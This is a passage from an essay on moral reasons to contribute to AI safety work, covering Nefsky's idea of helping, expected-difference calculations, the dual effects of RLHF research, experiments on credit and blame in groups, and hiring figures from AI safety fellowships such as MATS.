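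People have less latitude once they have taken on a particular job. A campaigner may skip a march because she organised the last three. But if an official at the AI Office learns that a developer has released a model without the tests it promised, her diligence last month doesn't excuse ignoring it. She was free to turn down the job, but now other people rely on her to act, and perhaps nobody else has the power to.

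### Work that helps both sides

Paul Christiano's early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may both help prevent an AI catastrophe and contribute to one. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the first model until the second model gives its answers high scores. The aim was to get AI systems to do what people want, which also makes them easier to sell.

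In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and said he was not persuaded by arguments that the work did net harm. He did not claim that such research is automatically good, and he warned against a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He responded to the criticism that RLHF made AI more profitable by arguing that it had little effect on companies' income at the time, because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy examples of good behaviour, works nearly as well.

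One critic who replied to Christiano was confused by this claim so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic said differed from GPT-3 in almost nothing except RLHF. The critic's best guess was that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, did as much for AI capabilities as an investment of about $10 billion, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. Another commenter thought RLHF would probably have been developed without the safety researchers. A team under John Schulman built ChatGPT, and the commenter thought that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would obviously have done this or something equally good.

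That defence reduces the benefits along with the harms. If Schulman's team would have developed RLHF about as early, then Christiano's work did little to speed up AI, but it also gave alignment researchers little that they wouldn't soon have had. The same participant conceded that the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that most of the research that followed it didn't work well on GPT-3. A defender could still argue that the head start helped safety more than business, for instance by giving researchers time to find the method's faults before companies depended on it, but that argument needs evidence of what people did with the extra time.

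Even if nobody else had been about to develop RLHF, and Christiano could have foreseen both effects, it is unclear how he could have subtracted one helping reason from the other. Both reasons concern the same outcome, so the stakes are equal and only the sizes of the contributions differ. But one contribution adds to what people know about steering AI models and the other to the money available for building them, and Nefsky offers no unit for comparing the two.

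The two reasons can be compared by how much the work changes the chance of a catastrophe. If better steering lowered that chance by two percentage points and faster development raised it by three, the work would raise it by one point overall. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for RLHF.) But a researcher who is sure that he isn't pivotal would have to put both changes at zero, so he can't use this comparison to find out which of his reasons is stronger.

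Subtracting the risk someone adds from the risk they prevent would at least be less objectionable here than it usually is. A driver who runs over a stranger can't make up for it by rescuing two other people, because the stranger gets nothing out of the rescue. But a catastrophe would strike more or less everyone, so faster development endangers the same people whom better steering protects. This argument doesn't extend to smaller harms. If criminals use a more capable model to rob a pensioner, it is no comfort to her that the same research made a catastrophe less likely.

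An engineer might keep her capabilities job and give half her salary to safety research, hoping that the donation makes up for the job. People who buy carbon offsets reason similarly, and a good offset can work. If I emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and pay someone to remove a tonne straight away, the atmosphere holds no more than before. But the engineer's donation doesn't undo her work. Her company still has the model she improved, and the researchers she funds may study a danger unrelated to it. She can say only that the donation may have reduced the risk by more than her job increased it.

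An engineer might join an AI company because she expects to be more careful than whoever would otherwise get the post. If she is right, someone who cares only about results will have no complaint against her, but other people might. In Bernard Williams's example, George is a chemist offered a job in weapons research. His rival for the job would pursue the work with more zeal, so George would probably reduce the harm by taking it, yet many people think he has a strong reason to refuse. Anyone who agrees with them should accept that the engineer also has a strong reason not to join. Her carefulness may be a good enough reason to join anyway, but it doesn't remove the reason against joining.

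## Calculating the chance that one contributor decides the outcome

Kagan and other philosophers who judge acts by their results think Nefsky's idea of helping isn't needed to explain why the donors should pour. In their view, a small chance of changing the result is enough reason to pour if the stakes are enormous.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses the example of buying a chicken. One purchase seems to have no effect on how many chickens a supermarket orders, yet the industry would raise far fewer if several hundred thousand people stopped buying. Suppose a shop cancels a crate of 25 chickens for every 25 it fails to sell. A shopper who doesn't buy a chicken then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the cancellation, so on average she spares one chicken. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (Chappell, 2011) gives the general form of the argument, in which the chance of tipping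 the result is 1 in N but the result is N times as large. According to a post on the blog Practical Ethics, the argument holds as long as the shopper doesn't know how close she is to the purchase that triggers the change.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose that a safety project succeeds if at least k people contribute to it. You and n other people are deciding whether to contribute, and each of the others will do so with probability p, independently of the rest. You are pivotal if exactly k − 1 of them contribute. The chance of that is

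C(n, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k + 1)

The product of the two powers is the chance that a particular set of k − 1 people contributes and no one else does, and C(n, k − 1) is the number of such sets.

Suppose there are 999 other potential contributors, and success requires at least 500 contributions. Suppose also that success would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The expected number of lives you save by contributing is the chance that your contribution decides the outcome, times one percentage point, times eight billion.

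| What you believe about the others | Chance that you are pivotal | Chance that you prevent the catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes with p = 0.5 | About 2.5% | About 1 in 4,000 | About 2 million |
| Each contributes with p = 0.4 | About 4 in 100 billion | About 4 in 10 trillion | About 0.003 |
| p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | Exactly 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
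| You are 99% sure that p = 0.4, and otherwise have no idea | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 million | About 800 |

The chance in the second row is so low because about 400 of the others will contribute, give or take 15 or so, so a total of exactly 499 is extremely unlikely. The same formula gives the chance of a tied election. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) explains that this chance falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters if support is exactly even, but falls exponentially if either side has any lead.

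In the third row, every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely, so the total that makes you pivotal has a 1 in 1,000 chance. This happens to match an equal share of the credit. Kagan rejects the idea that each of n people is responsible for one nth of what they do together, because belonging to a group that has an effect doesn't mean that your own act has any. The calculation gives the same number without assuming equal shares of responsibility, because the number is your chance of changing the whole result.

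In the last row, a 1% doubt about the 0.4 figure makes you more than 200,000 times as likely to decide the outcome, and almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that you are wrong about the others.

For prevention work, the number of contributors needed is at least as uncertain as the number who will contribute. Suppose you knew exactly how many others would contribute, and it was fewer than 1,000, but the number needed was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Your chance of deciding the outcome would be 1 in 1,000. If you also thought there was an even chance that nothing anyone did would matter, because a catastrophe was already certain or ruled out, your chance would halve to 1 in 2,000.

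### Who can say that success never hinges on them

Philosophers have mostly debated this question in the case of voting. Jason Brennan, who thinks that voting to change the result is usually irrational, imagines a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the American presidential election of 2004, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One more vote for her then has an expected value of $4.77 × 10^−2650. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on knowing that the chance is exactly 50.5%, and nobody knows that before an election.

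In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett shows that a voter's chance of being decisive is at least 1 in N, where N is the number of citizens, if both candidates have at least a 10% chance of winning and two modest assumptions hold. The course page for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) sets out his numbers. One is a chance of at least 5% that the loser gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. If we read this as a narrow win for the candidate who was behind in the polls, the rest follows. The range covers at most N/20 possible totals, so each has a chance of at least 1 in N on average. A tie is closer to the forecast than any other result in the range, so it should be at least as likely as the average. At 1 in 122 million, a vote for Brennan's candidate would be worth about $135. (That is half of her $33 billion divided by the number of voters, because without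 your vote there would be a tie, which a coin toss might have settled in her favour.)

Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, reaches a similar conclusion about any election whose outcome isn't practically certain in advance. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch grant that Barnett has refuted the common belief that voters have no reason to try to change the outcome, but they think he accepts one key premise too quickly. They say his argument has a problem very similar to the one behind the pessimistic models he rejects, so it isn't clear how many real elections it covers.

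Under the third row's assumptions, a safety researcher who says his work won't decide whether the effort succeeds would be right 999 times in 1,000. To rule out that his work could be decisive, he would have to know how much work is needed, how much others will do, and that the two amounts are far apart. Few people know any of these things about preventing an AI catastrophe.

An engineer might say that someone else will build the dangerous system if she doesn't. In terms of expected difference, this excuse is exactly as strong as the researcher's. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her joining determines whether a company builds the system, and the system would add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, her joining causes 80,000 deaths in expectation.

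### Outcomes without a threshold

All of this assumes that, at some number of contributions, one more changes the outcome. Nefsky thinks there is no such number in Drops of Water, because one more drop can't change how a thirsty man feels, however much water he has already had.

Kagan and others reply with an argument modelled on the paradox of the heap. A thirsty traveller is given water one drop at a time and asked after each drop whether she is in pain. If a drop never changes how she feels, her answer should be the same after ten thousand drops, when she has drunk a pint, as before the first. That is absurd, so some drop must make a difference.

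Nefsky objects that, by the same reasoning, there would have to be one hair whose loss makes a man bald, and many philosophers think "bald" has no sharp boundary. Kagan's side can point out that the traveller's spoken answer must change at some particular drop, but Nefsky doubts that what people report always matches what they feel.

Barnett argues that a single drop can make a difference, without reasoning drop by drop. Ten thousand equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the one on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom then moves to the top, and everyone else moves down a step. She suffers far less, and each of the others loses only one drop. If a drop can't matter, none of them suffers more, so total suffering should fall. But the travellers are all alike and there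 is still one on every step, so total suffering must be the same as before.

Brian Hedden supports the same conclusion with a money pump, a series of trades that each look harmless but together leave someone worse off. The version in *Brian Hedden on consequentialism and collective action* (2020) comes from Parfit. In the desert, a man who is sure that one drop never matters might sell his pint of water a drop at a time, for a penny each. He would end up in agony, with a hundred dollars that he would gladly pay to have the water back.

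Barnett's argument is hard to refute, but the dispute matters less for prevention work than for the donors, because humanity either permanently loses control of AI or doesn't, and deaths come in whole numbers. If a catastrophe can kill more or fewer people, there are many points at which one more contribution could save someone, even if nobody can identify those points.

### Being far from the threshold

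A shopper may have evidence that her purchase won't change the outcome. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan and others that appealing to expected consequences doesn't solve the problem. He bases this on details such as the buffers in a supply chain, which may absorb small changes in demand before any farmer notices them. A shopper who knows about these buffers can be much more confident that she is far from the threshold than she would be if she relied on the average.

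Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that this argument works only if total demand is stable or predictable. People considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be very unsure how many others will soon do the same, so they can't be sure that the threshold will stay out of reach. He calls this a matter for reasonable dispute. AI policy seems even harder to predict than the demand for chicken, which supports Chappell's reply. But Budolfson's point still applies to particular projects. A researcher who learns that a company has chosen its method of testing models, and won't reconsider for years, has good evidence that another paper on a rival method won't change that decision.

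### Tiny probabilities

Other critics accept the calculation but doubt that anyone should act on it. Very large stakes can make almost any chance look worth taking, however small. A stranger who promises to save a trillion lives if you hand over your wallet is almost certainly lying, but handing it over could still have the higher expected value, because even a minute chance is multiplied by a trillion lives. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value in such cases.

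One remedy is to treat chances below some level as zero, but this can be disastrous when a whole group does it. If the thousand people in the worked example each ignore their 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, nobody contributes, and together they give up a one percentage point reduction in its probability. The chance of being decisive is also more ordinary than the stranger's promise. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips, where the chance of a fatal crash is far below 1 in 100,000, and few people call that fanatical. These replies are weaker at 4 in 10 trillion, the figure in the second row. At that chance, saving eight billion lives amounts to much less than one life saved in expectation, so a person could justify doing something else without a special rule.

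### Reasons in proportion to expected benefit

Someone who accepts all this may still find it more natural to say "I want to help" than "I might be decisive". In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) think that she can say so, provided that she measures her help by its expected benefits. They hold that, other things being equal, the strength of a reason to contribute to a collective effort must be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. They think that any theory needs this "proportionality requirement" to tell people which efforts to join.

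A good candidate for governor might have a commanding lead and plenty of volunteers while good candidates for the state legislature are in close races and short of help. The governor's race matters more, but Nye and colleagues think you clearly have more reason to volunteer in one of the close races. The same reasoning favours a safety researcher moving from a crowded problem to a neglected one.

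This challenges Nefsky's claim that a larger causal contribution gives a stronger reason, because the size of a contribution can be measured in two ways. A production measure looks at how large a part the act plays in a set of causes sufficient for the outcome. A dependence measure looks at how much the act raises the chance of the outcome. In one of their cases, two people are dying of poison, and you have a single dart loaded with antidote. One person needs one dart and the other needs two, and other rescuers have just fired one dart at each. By a production measure, you would contribute more by shooting the person who needs only one, since your dart would be enough by itself. But that person will live anyway, while the other will die without your dart.

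Nye and colleagues read Nefsky as using a production measure, limited to acts that aren't superfluous, and they offer a counterexample. You can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three other workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and none of them will if it doesn't. The night shift needs four organisers, and you have a 50% chance of persuading three others to join you. Your help can't decide the outcome on the day shift, because the other three are enough if they come forward and you can't succeed alone if they don't. On the night shift, there is a 50% chance that you complete the group. Yet on their reading of Nefsky, the two reasons to help are equally strong, because on either shift the effort has a 50% chance of success, it might fail for lack of organisers, and you would be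 one of four organisers if it succeeded.

A defender could give the same answer as in One Mechanism, where a single device releases all the water or none. If the day shift fails, it will be for lack of the bill, and your joining can't make up any part of that shortage. This answer gives the right verdict, but only by asking whether your act could make up the shortage, which is close to asking whether it could make a difference.

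Nye and colleagues want Nefsky to adopt a dependence measure openly. A voter in an American presidential election might have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it and a 50% chance of helping the better candidate win. With this measure, the voter can still say that she will probably help, but the degree of her help is proportional to how easily her vote could have been decisive. Nefsky would resist, because in a case without any threshold a dependence measure seems to leave a donor with no reason to give. Nye and colleagues answer that supporters of the expected consequences approach have extended it to vague probabilities and values.

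Nefsky's dilemma about Sunday drives raises the opposite worry, that expected benefits make our reasons too strong. With 80,000 expected lives at stake, those reasons might make it wrong to choose nearly any career except prevention work. Nye and colleagues reply that an act isn't wrong just because you had more reason to do something else. On the view they favour, whether an act is wrong also depends on things like whether other people ought to blame you for it.

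### Wanting the difference to be one's own

A person who calculates her expected difference can start to care more about making a difference than about the outcome. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Jacinta and Abdullah, who both see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does it. She is not acting out of pure benevolence, which the paper defines as preferring whatever is better. A researcher does much the same if he takes the last place on a safety team from a stronger applicant because he wants to be the one who helps.

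Uncertainty makes the problem harder to notice. Evie has $1,000 to give away and believes that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most good in expectation. But her gift will almost certainly do nothing, so she is tempted to give to a global health charity that is much more likely to achieve something modest. She would probably explain this as a dislike of risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that she dislikes the risk that *her own* gift achieves nothing. Someone averse to the risk of a terrible future might well have more reason to fund work on preventing catastrophes, although they say that this aversion can also give less reason to do so.

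They also show that people who dislike this kind of risk can do worse as a group. Rio and Renzo must each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives for certain but does slight harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will save four. Each prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives and done no harm. Two AI safety funders could make the same mistake if exactly one of two rival control methods would work, and both funders backed a mediocre third method to be sure of achieving something.

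Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. They suggest that people who want this may really want a meaningful life, but they doubt that someone who finds meaning in benevolence can coherently pursue that meaning at the expense of the people they mean to help. This criticism doesn't apply to a researcher who would be equally glad if another team solved his problem.

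### What one more safety worker achieves

The worked example assumes a threshold and a fixed number of contributors. To estimate what one more safety worker achieves, we also need some view of how the risk falls as the field grows. Suppose that each doubling of the number of safety workers cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Adding one person to a field of 1,000 then cuts the risk by about 1 in 70,000, and adding one to a field of 10,000 cuts it by about 1 in 700,000. If a doubling cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, both reductions would be a hundred times smaller. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much each doubling reduces the risk.

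Estimates of one voter's effect are better supported than estimates of one researcher's effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The 1 in 60 million figure is for an election held every four years, so forecasters can compare their models with past results. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes that happened or were avoided against which to check estimates of what one more researcher changes.

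As an illustration, Greaves and colleagues suppose that Evie's $1,000 gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference between human extinction and survival. If the effect grew in proportion to the money, spending the whole world's output for a year, which is more than $100 trillion, would cut the risk by only about one in ten trillion. Someone who believed that would have to think that humanity can do practically nothing to prevent extinction. By contrast, if a safety worker costs $200,000 a year and cuts the risk by 1 in 70,000 each year, every $1,000 buys a reduction of about 1 in 14 million. The two figures differ by a factor of about 70 quadrillion, mostly because they rest on opposite assumptions about whether a large effort would work.

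## Experiments on how people judge redundant help and redundant harm

Philosophers in this debate rely mostly on their own reactions to imagined cases, and Nefsky was only guessing when she wrote that ordinary voters already have the idea of helping without making a difference. Experiments can test such guesses by showing how people assign credit and blame, and whether they act worse when they expect their choice not to matter. They can't show that the credit is deserved or the behaviour justified. If nearly everyone thought that adding an unneeded pint to the water-cart earned no credit, Nefsky could still be right about the pint. But the results matter to any collective effort, because a bad argument can persuade people to stop contributing as easily as a good one can.

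### Credit and blame in teams

During a siege in London, three police marksmen shot a barrister who was pointing a shotgun at the police. The post-mortem found three wounds, each of which could have killed him. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, use the case to explain a formula that the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed for degrees of responsibility. Let N be the smallest number of other people's acts that would have to change to make a person pivotal. That person's responsibility is then

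1 / (N + 1)

Each marksman would have been pivotal if the other two had not fired, so each gets 1/3. If a committee of eleven elects someone by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch sides to make any one member pivotal, so each member gets 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six gets 1. The shares don't have to add up to 1, unlike in Glover's idea that each of a hundred bandits causes a hundredth of the harm.

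Lagnado and colleagues compared the formula with the judgements of 40 people recruited online. The participants read about teams in a game show, where each player had to click on a moving dot often enough to pass. They used a slider to rate how responsible one player, A, was for the team's result. In one set of four results, the rules of the challenge stayed the same and only the other players' performances varied. A's average rating was 48 when two other performances would have had to change to make A pivotal, and 58 when one would have had to change. When A was pivotal, the average was 82 in one case and 90 in another. The ratings appear to be out of 100, so a player whose performance changed nothing still got more than half as much responsibility as a pivotal one.

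People also cared about how much the team had needed A beforehand. Suppose every member of a team fails. A was pivotal if one success would have been enough to win, but not if everyone had to succeed, because then the team would have lost even if A had succeeded. The formula therefore gives A more responsibility when one success was enough, but participants gave A more when everyone was needed. Preventing an AI catastrophe may also require every company to succeed, so people might have little sympathy for a company that lost control of its system and pointed out that its rivals had lost control of theirs.

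In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested whether a player's blame for a team's loss depends on which teammates succeed. Each team had four players and won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. In an AI case, A and B might be two research teams looking for the same method of controlling AI, and C and D two companies that would both have to use it. In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem rated how much each player was to blame for a loss, and in the second, 61 students in London did the same for a differently worded version.

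| Who failed | Blame for A, Jerusalem (7-point scale) | Blame for A, London (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| All four players | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| A, C and D | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| A, B and D | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| A and B only, so A is pivotal | not tested | 6.95 |

The students blamed A less when B had succeeded, because B had already done the job that A failed to do. C's success made no clear difference, although the formula gives A more responsibility in that case. The second and third rows would match if people divided a fixed amount of blame among those who failed. The students evidently understood how the tasks fitted together, but they still gave A a fair amount of blame when B had succeeded.

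People did hold non-pivotal members responsible, but they may have been rating how well A played, so these ratings may not support Nefsky. In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado 2010), participants and three computer players each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated picture. Lagnado and colleagues report that when every player had to be within two of the right answer, people blamed a player who was out by four more than one who was out by three, although either error was enough to lose the game. People might similarly credit a safety researcher who did excellent work that nobody needed, because he was good at his job.

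In the experiments closest to the philosophers' closed cases, players took turns. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, found that people gave the last player less credit or blame if the earlier players had already settled the team's result. This fits Nefsky's view that a contribution counts for less once it comes too late to matter, but it fits her opponents' view equally well, because the last player also had no chance of changing the result. To separate the two views, an experiment would need a contribution that could still help but could not make a difference, and a game with a fixed winning score doesn't provide one.

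### Whether credit follows the same pattern as blame

Redundancy reduces both credit and blame. In one version of the triangle game, the team won if at least one player got the right answer, and players got less credit for a win when more teammates had also been right. In another version, one bad answer lost the game, and players got less blame for a loss when more teammates had also done badly. The same pattern would hold if people split a fixed amount of credit or blame among everyone who deserved some, which is why Zultan and colleagues designed the uneven teams. They asked only about blame, so their results don't show whether people are as careful about who could replace whom when giving credit.

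People may still spread credit more widely than blame. In *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer*, Schein, Jackson and colleagues report seven studies, with 1,052 participants in total, on subjects including sports championships and business decisions. People tended to praise many members of a group for a success but blame fewer for a failure. If humanity gets through the development of AI safely, a safety researcher could therefore expect a share of the praise without proving that his papers were decisive. The same habit would favour an engineer at a company that caused a catastrophe, since the public might blame a few executives and forget the hundreds of people who built the system.

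An engineer might also escape moral judgement because she only carried out others' decisions. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), people blamed those who made a decision when it turned out badly, but did not praise them for the same decision when it turned out well. People did not show this asymmetry toward those who carried the decision out. The experimenters think this suggests that people judge implementers less in moral terms. The public may see the engineer this way, but that doesn't give her a better excuse.

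None of these game experiments compares redundant harm with redundant prevention, because the outcome of a game neither harms anyone nor saves anyone from harm. A better test would keep the numbers fixed and change only what the people do. For example, five people could each open a sluice gate when three open gates are enough to flood a village, or each close a gate when three closed gates are enough to save it. If participants blamed each person who opened a gate much more than they credited each person who closed one, that would support the suspicion that people accept "it would have happened anyway" more readily from someone who failed to help than from someone who did harm.

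### Acting worse when nobody is sure to be pivotal

Rating other people's choices requires no sacrifice, so people might judge non-pivotal contributors generously without being willing to contribute themselves. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) gave participants a real choice, made individually, between taking €10 and letting a healthy mouse die, or refusing the money and saving it. Other participants made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. If anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died. Falk and colleagues told participants afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals, which would all have died without the experiment.

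The study had 252 participants, mostly university students. Among those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, although members of a group were deciding about eight mice rather than one. The difference is about as small as the study could reliably detect (p = 0.04). But every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all of the groups' mice died, while fewer than half of the mice died when people decided alone.

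Falk and colleagues explain the result with a version of the expected difference calculation. Let c be how bad the deaths of the eight mice are for a participant, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them. Let p be the chance that all seven of the others refuse. Refusing saves the mice only if the others refuse too, so someone who cares only about results should refuse if

p × c > 1

If people have a 10% chance of being pivotal, they will refuse only if the mice matter to them more than ten times as much as the money. Once some people take the money, the others are less likely to be pivotal and have more reason to take it too, so more and more of them may do so.

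The participants' own estimates of p support this explanation. Those who thought they had a better chance of being pivotal were clearly less likely to take the money. But 17.9% of those who put their chance at exactly zero refused anyway. Some of them may have misunderstood the game, but others probably had a rule against killing for money regardless of the result.

The same team repeated the experiment with a donation in place of the mice. A participant deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. For a group of eight, the charity got €120 if everyone gave up the money and nothing if anyone kept it. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. The group members then learned that someone had destroyed the donation, and about 71% of them kept the money when they played again. People who decided alone behaved almost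 the same way in both rounds.

These two experiments come fairly close to comparing harm with a failure to help, because one asked people to cause deaths and the other to withhold a gift. Being in a group raised the share of people who chose selfishly by about 13 percentage points with the mice and 19 with the donation. But each condition had only about 120 people, so the roughly 6-point difference between these increases could easily be chance, and the stakes also differed.

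In a third version of the donation game, group members chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had done. About 32% of those who found the donation intact took the money, compared with about 95% of those who found that someone had already destroyed it. The second group may still have had a weak reason to refuse, which the €10 outweighed. But the result suggests that an AI company will find it hard to hold back once its staff believe that a rival has already released something as dangerous.

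The mouse game resembles a situation in which several companies must all refrain from releasing a dangerous system. It is a worse model of safety research, which can succeed without some of its many contributors. It also can't show whether people respond to the idea of helping apart from the idea of making a difference, because a group saved its mice only if all eight members refused, which made each refusal pivotal. If five refusals out of eight were enough, people could help without making a difference.

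Accurate information may even have made people less generous. In the first round of the donation game, the chance that seven randomly chosen participants would all give up the money was 0.22%. Participants thought they were much more likely to be pivotal than that, and some probably gave up the money for that reason. After they learned from the result that they had been too hopeful, more of them kept it. A campaign that relies on supporters overestimating their influence could likewise lose them after a defeat. Nefsky's account gives a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on this mistake, but none of these experiments tested whether people who hear that reason keep contributing.

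### Thinking about the people one can't help

People can become discouraged from helping even when they don't doubt that their own contribution works. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes an earlier study in which people were less willing to send clean water to a refugee camp of 250,000 people than to one of 11,000, even though the water could save 4,500 lives in either camp.

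Their own first experiment involved 94 Swedish students who had just earned 70 kronor. Some read about one hungry child their money would help. Others read about two children and learned that their money would go to one of them. The average donation was 26.5 kronor for the single child and 20.2 kronor for one of the two. Västfjäll and colleagues later call these donations hypothetical, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people actually give.

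The other experiments measured feelings, mainly the "warm glow" that people expected from giving. In a survey of 543 Americans, the average was 54.9 out of 100 for helping one child, 50.8 when there was another child the donor could not help, and 47.1 when there were six such children. These differences are small compared with the variation between people. The effect also did not always appear. In the comparison between separate groups, people who could help two children reported no less warm glow when there was a third they could not help.

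A further experiment suggests that the loss of warm glow doesn't come from judging the help to be less useful. Pictures of plain shapes next to the child made no difference, but unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, reduced the warm glow about as much as the children who couldn't be helped did, even though a picture of a shark has no bearing on how effective a donation is. So a campaigner who spends her evenings reading about AI dangers she can do nothing about might take less satisfaction in working on one she can affect, even if she has never doubted that her work helps. Reading less about the other dangers might change that, but an argument that her work helps probably wouldn't.

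## Records of AI safety research: is the work short of people?

On Nefsky's account, a safety researcher has a reason to work only if a catastrophe might happen partly because people do too little safety research. The world may need more of that research without needing more people who want to do it. Several good candidates may be competing for each post, or AI systems may soon do the work more cheaply than any of them. Records of hiring and of early attempts to automate the research help show what one more researcher would add.

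### How many people do the work

According to one person's count from September 2025, about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 or so on governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same person had estimated 300 and 100. To make the count, they found organisations using Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff at each one worked on AI safety.

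The figures are rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that it gave his centre 10 people when he would have said 18. Many Chinese groups are missing, and so are academics who study AI safety without using the label. He expected the list to leave out more people than it wrongly included.

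Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most powerful models, employed only 85 of the technical safety researchers. These companies employ thousands of people, but many of them sell products or run offices, so the totals don't give an exact ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. The difference in growth is clearer. Technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, whereas the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, according to the forum post *AI safety undervalues founders*.

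A small headcount doesn't prove a shortage. Since many companies can use the same published methods, safety research needn't grow as fast as the companies do. But if each new generation of models has new faults, a field that grows by a fifth a year will probably fall behind.

### Applicants without places

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors who are established safety researchers. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026.

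| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stage where mentors review applications | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of its applicants. Fellowships in the field now typically accept 1% to 5%, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one in a hundred applicants was accepted to a programme with ten places. Jobs that involve no research are just as competitive. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations roles.

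Anthropic's fellowship has grown quickly, though its call for applications doesn't give the number of applicants. Anthropic planned a pilot of 10 to 15 fellows, with a deadline in January 2025. By the autumn of 2026, it had taken more than 200, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on safety. If that share holds for all 200, about 70 fellows will have joined, more than the 40 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count for the whole company.

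Acceptance rates make the surplus of talent look larger than it is. Someone who applies to five programmes is counted five times, and someone who reapplies to the same programme the next year is counted again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Many of those turned away may also not have been ready. The mentors ranked 189 people, and all of them got an offer or a place on the waiting list. MATS can therefore be sure of only 63 people who missed out even though a mentor would have taken them. The true number could be higher, because mentors with one or two places to fill had little reason to rank more people.

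The SPAR programme, which also matches people with research mentors, tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places and that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small. Some people think this undermines the case for joining the field. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, pointed out that each new job on a well-known careers board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, so the field hardly looks neglected.

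Yet researchers in the field describe the opposite problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. Both reports could be true if the field lacks people who can turn a direction into a project and supervise a beginner through it. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the constraint on organisations was a lack of senior researchers able to mentor juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reaches the same conclusion about technical research, and finds the routes into policy work less robust.

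Job advertisements point the same way. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) reports 69 openings at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, and organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

Willing mentors are not scarce, however. For summer 2025, MATS received applications from 115 prospective mentors and ran the program with 57. A year later it had 100 mentors, 75% more, but only 120 fellows, 22% more. If MATS had lacked only mentors, the numbers of mentors and fellows would probably have grown at more similar rates. Money and each mentor's standards may also limit the number of places.

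### One filled vacancy

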